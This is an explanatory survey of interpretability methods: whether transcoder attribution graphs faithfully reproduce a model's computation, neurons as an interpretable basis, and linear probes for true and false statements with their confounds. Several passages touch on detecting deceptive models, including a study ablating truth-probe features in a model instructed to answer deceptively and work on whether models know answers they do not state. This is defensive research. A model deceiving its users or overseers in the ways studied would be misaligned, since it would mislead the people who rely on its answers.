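A graph can make good predictions even if its steps differ from the model's. For example, one program can multiply 3 by 4 by adding 3 four times, and another by looking up the answer in a table. Their outputs match, but the second program fails on numbers missing from its table, and deleting one table entry breaks only one product. A researcher who mistook one program for the other would make wrong predictions about unusual inputs and interventions.

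Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement model reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Training pushes a transcoder to match the MLP output at every layer, which is stricter than matching only the final answer. But Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match on the training texts would not guarantee faithfulness. A plausible explanation would not guarantee it either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

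A hand-built network with two MLP layers shows how a cross-layer transcoder can match perfectly and still be wrong. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and reports whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If they are the other way round, f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

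i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The result is 1 only if both pairs differ. The network therefore computes the comparisons from the inputs, then the result from the comparisons.

The network has only 16 possible inputs, and both a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce its MLP outputs exactly on all of them. The per-layer transcoder kept the chain, with second-layer features that read the comparisons. The cross-layer transcoder never activated a second-layer feature and used eight first-layer features instead. Four of these each recognized one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote both the comparisons and the final result. The other four recognized pairs that did not differ and corrected the outputs.

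A graph of this transcoder would have arrows from the inputs to the comparisons and from the inputs to the result, but none from the comparisons to the result. A researcher can expose this error by deleting e, f, g and h before the second layer uses them. The original network can then never output "true", but the same deletion doesn't change the replacement's result, which comes directly from the first layer.

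The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It penalizes each active feature according to tanh(c · ‖W_dec‖ · a), where a is the feature's activation and ‖W_dec‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the feature's decoders. Suppose that c and a are both 1, and that each layer the feature writes to requires a decoder of length 1.

| Arrangement | Decoder length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
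| One feature writes to one layer | 1 | 0.76 |
| One feature writes to two layers | √2, or 1.41 | 0.89 |
| Two features write to one layer each | 1 and 1 | 1.52 |

Writing to a second layer adds 0.13 to an active feature's sparsity penalty, while activating a separate feature there adds 0.76. The length of the feature's joined decoder vectors grows only with the square root of the number of layers, and the tanh flattens the penalty further. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, so it will favor a shortcut that achieves both over the true chain.

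One possible remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder separately. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, a similar change made little difference to how active features were spread across the layers. Another is to let a feature write only to the next few layers. Training would then require less compute, but shortcuts would still be possible within that range.

### Shortcuts in language models

The toy network makes the shortcut easy because four features can memorize every case with a "true" answer. A language model handles far too many combinations for a transcoder to memorize this way, so the transcoder may have to learn more of the real steps. In addition problems, for example, a transcoder cannot get from separate digits to the answer without something like the lookup-table features, by the argument about sums of 5. It could still skip the features for sums, because lookup-table features can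 raise the logits directly, and in Haiku the "6 and 9" feature does promote answers that end in 5.

Real models show signs of the same bias. A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while matching per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but in per-layer graphs they built up steadily with depth.

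The two kinds of graph can also suggest different explanations. The MIT license, a standard software license, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell", its per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which are active on many texts besides licenses. These features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 other verb lists and in none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented license that the model could not have memorized. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and connected the answer mostly to features for individual words. A researcher with only the cross-layer graph would conclude that the model recites the license from memory, while one with the per-layer graph would conclude that it partly relies on general grammar.

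No one knows the true circuit in Gemma, so this comparison can't show which graph is right overall. But the steering results make it hard to dismiss the verb features as an artifact of the per-layer transcoder.

This makes the path lengths on the Copenhagen prompt, 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer one, harder to interpret. Merging layers loses nothing of interest if they only strengthen the same "Copenhagen" signal, but it removes a step of reasoning if one layer computes something that a later layer turns into something else. Layers that only strengthen a signal should write in much the same direction, so different directions suggest a separate step. A stronger test is to block the earlier layer's effect on the later one in the original model and see whether the answer changes.

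### Measuring faithfulness

A graph's influence scores have a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating features on other features. This is encouraging, but Ameisen and colleagues applied each ablation only to the feature's own layer and the next two. As in the Dallas tests, the most direct effects in those layers are almost certain to agree with the graph.

A broader test compares how the local replacement model and the original model respond to the same disturbance. The researchers changed the residual stream at one position in both models, either by altering an earlier feature or by adding a feature's encoder direction or a random direction, and compared the resulting changes at each later layer. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two changes match. It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles.

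One layer after the disturbance, the similarity was about 0.8, though it ranged from 0.6 to 0.8 in the more detailed results. The normalized squared error, which also counts differences in size, was about 0.4. The errors compounded over later layers. The directions drifted apart gradually, while the sizes of the changes could become very inaccurate, possibly because the local replacement model keeps its normalization fixed. All these measurements come from the 18-layer model, not Haiku.

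Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately but were slightly less faithful under these disturbances, so lower reconstruction error does not by itself bring a transcoder's steps closer to the model's. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. The per-layer ones had smaller errors after one layer, but in the largest versions those errors grew somewhat faster over several layers. Despite the toy network example, these results do not show that the cross-layer design is less faithful overall.

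These results are hard to reconcile with the successful interventions on addition and on the Dallas prompt. The discrepancy arises partly because those interventions were an easier test. Researchers changed whole groups of features, often strongly, and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. A graph can pass this test and still be wrong about what a particular feature contributes at a particular layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with substantial room for improvement.

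### From one prompt to a general rule

Even a faithful graph of 36 + 59 would explain only that sum. For other behaviours, the features may change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active in only some of the contexts, and features in larger transcoders tended to be even more specialized. A circuit traced from one of these prompts therefore could not be the model's general method for producing the word.

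Transcoders seem to offer a way to find general rules, because part of the connection between two features is the same on every prompt. Researchers call this part the virtual weight, V(s→t), of a source feature s on a target feature t. In the invented Dallas graph, the virtual weight between "Texas" and "say Austin" was 0.6. It covers only what passes through the residual stream at one position, and whatever attention carries between positions depends on the prompt.

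The difficulty is that feature directions overlap, so almost every pair of features has some virtual weight. As an invented example, a feature for octopuses might write slightly along the direction that a feature for tax law reads. If the two are never active on the same text, the connection has no effect, but it still appears in the list of weights. Such connections are called interference weights.

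Virtual weights caused by interference are not all small. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest virtual weights for a feature that promotes names of games connected it to features with no clear link to games. In a larger sample, many pairs of features with extremely large positive weights were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Some of those pairs may matter on rarer texts, but interference is the more likely explanation for most of them.

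To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

adjusted weight = V(s→t) · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

E stands for the average over many tokens, and a_s and a_t are the two activations. If the features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. The adjustment made the connections of the game feature much easier to interpret, but it can also inflate a tiny weight merely because two features often occur together. It also removes important connections in which one feature always switches another off, because the two are never active together. For example, it could remove the connections through which "known name" features switch off "can't answer" in Haiku.

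For addition, the researchers used a simpler solution and kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from features for "6 and 9" and for "7 and 8". This is good evidence that the circuit for 36 + 59 is part of a general method, but the approach requires a set of problems small enough to list in full.

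### Neurons as an alternative

Many of these difficulties come from the transcoder, which researchers introduced because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover some of the early evidence for superposition in image models and now thinks that he and others misread it. In one well-known case, an image model seemed to store its car detector among unrelated dog neurons, but he finds that no later neuron reads that combination.

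When Cammarata retrained the same image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where he had once found almost none. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, his preliminary audits suggest that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, since neurons in many current models can take either sign. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that start detecting related patterns during training, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes.

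Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into many smaller ones, called experts, and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy, though random texts are an easy comparison. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

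In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone, an Anthropic fellow, and Lisa Dunlap, also at Anthropic, tested three standard objections to using neurons for interpretability.

| Objection | Finding |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to several unrelated things | It contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
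| Facts are spread over many neurons | They are, but the neurons involved mostly represent related concepts |

The first finding depends on looking at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons can detect harmful text, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

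Earlier comparisons favoured other units over neurons. *Circuit Tracing* tested neurons with their weak activations ignored, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on its measures of accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that combinations of neurons explained more than single neurons in AlexNet, an image model from 2012. If Cammarata is right that flaws in older architectures made their neurons messy, the AlexNet result may not carry over to current language models.

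*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises a more direct challenge. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, that share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased.

| Family | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
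|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

By comparison, Haiku's transcoder had 235 active features on an average token, although it reproduces the model far less accurately. The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 percent. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12 percent.

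These counts measure what a model needs to predict text in general, and a circuit for one task can be much smaller. Kantamneni and Tegmark left about 4,600 of GPT-J's neurons (1 percent) unchanged and fixed the rest at their average values. The model still answered 80 percent of the addition prompts correctly. According to inneratom-ai, earlier work by the research group Transluce also showed that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful.

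The other open question is whether descriptions of neurons hold up on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that the field originally aimed to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activations well on ordinary text may fail on a jailbreak, where transcoders also fail.

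A graph built from the model's own neurons avoids the error in the toy network because it has no transcoder to merge or skip MLP steps. The steps may still be hard to understand, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's most important addition neurons with formulas that preserved roughly 75 percent of their performance, but could not work out how those neurons compute the sum of two angles.

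## True and false statements: what a linear probe measures

A linear probe works on the original model's activations, so it doesn't rely on a replacement model whose steps might differ from the original's. Many researchers have trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, hoping to learn whether a model holds information that contradicts its answers. They mostly use plain factual statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The labels mark which statements are false, but a false statement isn't necessarily deceptive, because the speaker may be mistaken.

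### Training a probe

The researcher first collects statements labelled true or false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote sets of statements, using a fixed pattern for each set. Some paired cities with the right or wrong country, and others gave the meanings of Spanish words or compared two numbers. Marks and Tegmark chose facts that the models were very likely to know, because a model that has never learned where a city is can't represent a claim about its location as true or false.

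The model computes a vector for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which activations to probe. Marks and Tegmark chose by activation patching in LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. They gave it a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations in three places moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The activations over the city's name probably only identify the city, and those over the prompt's last token already contain the answer. The third place was the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model could have combined the city with the country, so they probed the full stop at layer 15.

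Many studies use less compute to choose a layer. Researchers either pick a middle layer by rule of thumb or train a probe at every layer and keep the best, as *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes. If they try every layer, they need a separate set of statements to choose the layer. Otherwise, the chosen layer's score on the test set may be partly due to luck.

The researcher then fits a direction θ. The usual method is logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that a statement with activation vector x is true:

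p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and b is a constant. With y = 1 for true statements and y = 0 for false ones, training looks for the θ and b that minimize

L = −Σ [ y · log p(x) + (1 − y) · log(1 − p(x)) ] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term penalizes a long θ, which discourages the probe from fitting noise.

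A simpler method needs no training loop. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

After subtracting the overall average from every activation, the researcher counts a positive dot product with θ as "true".

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on statements not used to fit it. One of Marks and Tegmark's sets has 354 statements, while the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions. With more dimensions than statements, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80 percent of a set and tested on the other 20 percent. They also tested each probe on entirely different sets, which is much harder.

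### How sentence length can contaminate the direction

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is 2 for a long statement and −2 for a short one. In the training data, three-quarters of the true statements are long and three-quarters of the false ones are short. The true statements then average (1, 1) and the false ones (−1, −1), so the difference of means is (2, 2).

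| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (2, 2) | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (1, 2) | 6 | True |
| True, short | (1, −2) | −2 | False |
| False, long | (−1, 2) | 2 | True |
| False, short | (−1, −2) | −6 | False |

This probe classifies statements by length alone. It is still right on 75 percent of new statements from the same source, where length and truth have the same correlation, but on only half of statements whose length is unrelated to their truth. If the researcher uses equal numbers of long and short statements in each class, the difference of means becomes (2, 0) and the problem disappears. Logistic regression could avoid the problem without balancing, since the first number separates the classes perfectly. But if every true statement were long and every false one short, neither method could distinguish truth from length.

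Balancing the data doesn't solve every problem, because a model's directions can overlap. Suppose long statements contribute (2, 2), short ones contribute (−2, −2), and each class has equal numbers of long and short statements.

| Statement | Activation | Difference of means, (2, 0) | Logistic regression, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, short | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
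| False, long | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, short | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

Logistic regression finds a direction perpendicular to the length direction, which classifies every statement correctly but is 45 degrees from the truth direction. The difference of means finds the truth direction exactly but misclassifies half the statements. A more accurate probe can therefore give a worse estimate of the direction in which the model represents the concept.

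Steering by adding (1, −1) to a false statement's activation makes its truth component positive but also moves its length component a quarter of the way from long to short. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means, θ, for this reason. When they test on statements from the same source, they correct for overlap by classifying with θᵀΣ⁻¹x instead of θ · x, where Σ describes how activations vary around their class averages. They still use θ as their estimate of the truth direction.

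### From image models to truth directions

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image models. They compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, since probes measure the model without influencing it. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent near the output. The error fell because later layers put information about the photograph into a form that a weighted sum can use, even though they cannot contain more of that information than the input did. A linear probe measures how much of the information is available in that form.

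Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without labels. They turned each yes–no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and trained a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. For each pair, training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To keep the probe from merely detecting the word "Yes", the researchers subtracted the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and did the same for the "No" texts.

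Across several models, the probe was right on 71.2 percent of questions, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. Prefacing the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but did not lower the probe's accuracy.

However, the formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks could satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method assumes knowledge is the most prominent difference left after the subtraction, which may be wrong. The method also doesn't identify which of the probe's two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues reported results for the better of the two possible labellings.

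Marks and Tegmark went back to labelled data and tested whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on statements comparing numbers classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy, which a shared vocabulary could hardly explain.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

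A probe can be accurate because it did the work itself, learning the answers from activations that merely identify the words.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

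| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large neural network is nearly as good at memorizing arbitrary labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

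*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. Selectivity therefore partly reflects this difference between the two tasks.

If a control for a truth probe gives each statement its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new statements, so the control only confirms that guessing is right half the time. A more useful control assigns random labels to something that recurs across statements, such as the country. If a probe can learn that every statement mentioning Canada counts as "true", it has a shortcut that might also help it predict the real labels.

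*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels to check whether its probes rely on position. The probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The paper evaluates probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than their shuffled-label versions, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B.

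### Untrained networks as a baseline

Even a selective probe may detect something that the model never learned. The "dead salmon" paper by Méloux and colleagues takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis of a dead fish's brain scans seemed to find a response to human emotions. They propose running the same analysis on a system that cannot have the ability in question, here a copy of the network with random weights. After training probes on 100 such copies, they calculate

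p = (1 + number of copies whose probe did at least as well) / 101

If no random copy matches the trained model, p is about 0.01. This comparison was run on BERT, an older Google language model, and Pythia-160M, a small open one.

| Property | Model | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer was distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were better |
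| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Clearly better by the final layers |

On film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, which the usual comparison would have counted as a success. Words like "awful" already reveal a review's sentiment, and random layers preserve much of that information, so the result doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment. The place names show this more directly, because in that test the random copies kept the trained word embeddings. Probes on these embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates, and probes after all the random layers still explained about 38 percent. Alain and Bengio had seen a related effect in an untrained network for recognizing digits, where random layers reduced the probes' error from 8 to 2 percent. Comparing a model with this baseline therefore measures what the trained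 layers add to the input, not whether the information is there.

Truth should be harder to read from an untrained network because it depends on the city and country together, which is also why addition needs lookup-table features. A probe that only adds a score for the city to a score for the country can't rank both true pairs, Paris–France and Rome–Italy, above both false ones, Paris–Italy and Rome–France. A network with random weights may mix the two words in ways that remove this limit, but it has learned no geography, so it shouldn't help with cities absent from the probe's training data. This reasoning assumes a balanced dataset, because if some countries appear mostly in true statements, the probe can again succeed from single words.

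### Truth or something correlated with it

A probe may detect a property that the model has learned but that only tends to accompany truth, such as how likely a statement is. In ordinary text, likely statements are often true. For the statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.95. When "not" was added to the same statements, the correlation was −0.89, because the words that usually follow "does not mean" sound familiar but make the sentence false.

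Marks and Tegmark used this reversal as a control. They trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims, then tested them on true and false statements. These probes did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on sets where likely statements tended to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalized better, so the models represent more than plausibility. But the researchers could not separate truth from properties such as being commonly believed, because they used only uncontroversial facts.

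*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements are almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but from layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements is close to 0. This means they almost always score false negated statements above true ones, whereas guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handles both kinds of statement. Choosing a layer by its accuracy on affirmative statements would therefore not reveal the problem.

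Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a two-direction account of truth, on which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds. In their model,

activation = average + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

Here τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while the separation along t_P changes sign under negation. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2. A true affirmative statement then scores 1 + 4 = 5, but a true negated one scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe misclassifies it as false. If t_P had length 0.5 instead, the negated statement would score 0.75 and the probe would classify it correctly. A general direction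 that grows stronger with depth would therefore produce the observed pattern across layers. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

A direction fitted with this model can still work after the language model is fine-tuned. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one in Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions of that model. On 200 new statements, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the threshold was set to accept only 1 percent of false statements, it typically recognized only half of the true ones, so a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe classifies individual statements reliably.

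A single direction may also not cover every kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements and found both general directions and directions specific to a subject. Probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, but not to some kinds of lying.

Probes for less well-defined concepts can fail much more badly. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to judge language learners' proficiency from their essays, which came from nine collections in seven languages. On new essays from the same collections, the probes' average agreement with human ratings was 0.587, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they left a whole collection out of training and tested on it, agreement fell to 0.379, only 0.043 above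 a baseline that used essay, sentence and word length.

This may be because proficiency levels differ so much between the collections. Only two of the 806 Italian essays are above the lower intermediate level, compared with more than three-quarters of the essays in one of the English collections. A probe that recognizes Italian can therefore make a good guess about proficiency without assessing the writing. More flexible neural-network probes failed in the same way as linear ones. Testing on a collection left out of training exposes this shortcut, which an ordinary random split would hide.

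Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, combine several controls in one study of 25 models. They compare pairs of sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They count a probe as successful only if it beats a probe trained on shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. They also probe the token just before the error, where neither sentence is yet ungrammatical and a probe for grammar should detect no difference. To check that the probes respond to grammar and not to some other property, they test them on sentences that differ in plausibility, emotional tone or truth. The probes transferred across many kinds of grammatical error, and differences in plausibility, tone or truth could not fully account for their success.

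### Present but unused

Even if a probe passes all these tests, the model may still not use what the probe detects, because a later layer can discard it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple proof that this can happen. A later layer of ReLU neurons with large negative constants outputs zero for every input, however well an earlier layer separated the inputs.

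As a control, Marks and Tegmark asked models to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE" and added or subtracted the probe's direction in the activations at the end of each statement. They scaled each direction so that adding it moved the probe's output from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. In the table below, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled altered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. The probes learned from statements about cities and their negations, but the test used statements about Spanish words.

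| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Burns and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

The three methods were about equally accurate as classifiers, but in the smaller model the difference of means was far more effective at changing the answer. One would expect this gap if logistic regression had tilted its direction away from overlapping features, as in the sentence-length example.

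These results show that the directions affect how the models label statements, but not that they represent truth exactly. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means probe trained on likely and unlikely endings scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the same test, even though it was a poor truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark suspect it got these scores because likely Spanish translations are usually also true. The test also doesn't show that a model uses the same direction when it writes ordinary text without being asked to judge a statement.

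Such an effect can mislead, as it does with the truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues split into features. Ablating 16 of the features the probe shared with the model changed the answer from "True" to "False" on 86 of 800 statements, and from "False" to "True" on only 4. The model had been instructed to answer deceptively. Removing the features took away evidence for "True" but did not make the model honest, since its answers were no more accurate than before.

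A model's activations can also contain information that the model fails to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines errors in a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model answered incorrectly, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 74 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a model can be described as knowing the answer and saying something else, using two older models, GPT-2-XL and GPT-J. Probes were more accurate than the models' answers on all three datasets. On most of them, though, the probe and the model rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Usually at least one of the two had low confidence, and the probe's confidence matched its accuracy better than the model's did.

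The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on question–answer pairs, the fine-tuned model was 4 to 7 points more accurate than the probe on two datasets and slightly less accurate on the third. In four of six cases, combining the probe with the original model's answers worked better than the probe alone, so each contained information that the other lacked.

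### Concepts that are not linear

A linear probe can fail even when the concept is present, if no weighted sum of the activations can detect it. Suppose the true statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have an average of (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. Multiplying the two numbers separates the classes, since the product is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A small neural network can learn such a rule, so researchers often train one alongside the linear probe.

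In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) did this for a different concept, whether the model is about to succeed. Their probes use activations from the end of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The AUROCs below are for mathematics questions answered by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort. The last column shows the AUROCs of a linear classifier that uses only the words of the question.

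| Reasoning effort | Questions answered correctly | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

At high effort, the linear probe was barely better than using the words alone, while the neural network recovered most of the lost accuracy. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still there but has become less linear. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one row of results. On programming tasks at high effort, the linear probe scored 0.69 and the neural network 0.64. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, the linear probe scored 0.91 and the neural network 0.56. A more flexible probe can fit noise more easily and may need more examples.

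When a neural network probe outperforms a linear probe, control tasks become more important, because the network's advantage may come from memorizing. A linear probe may also fail because the researcher's description of the concept doesn't match how the model represents it, as when the researcher probes for "black" but the Othello model represents "my stone". Trying another description takes little effort and keeps the probe simple.

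### Directions that change during a conversation

All these tests assume that a direction keeps its meaning as the text grows longer. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes–no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then added questions at different points in a conversation, supplied each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activations over the word "Yes" or "No". Their summary measure is

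margin = Σ over questions of [ score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer) ]

A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores the wrong answers above the right ones.

A very short prompt was enough to cause this. After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and two example questions followed with reversed answers, the margin on new questions became negative. The probe may have learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on data that included opposite-day prompts, still labelled according to the facts, so that it had to distinguish the true answer from the expected one.

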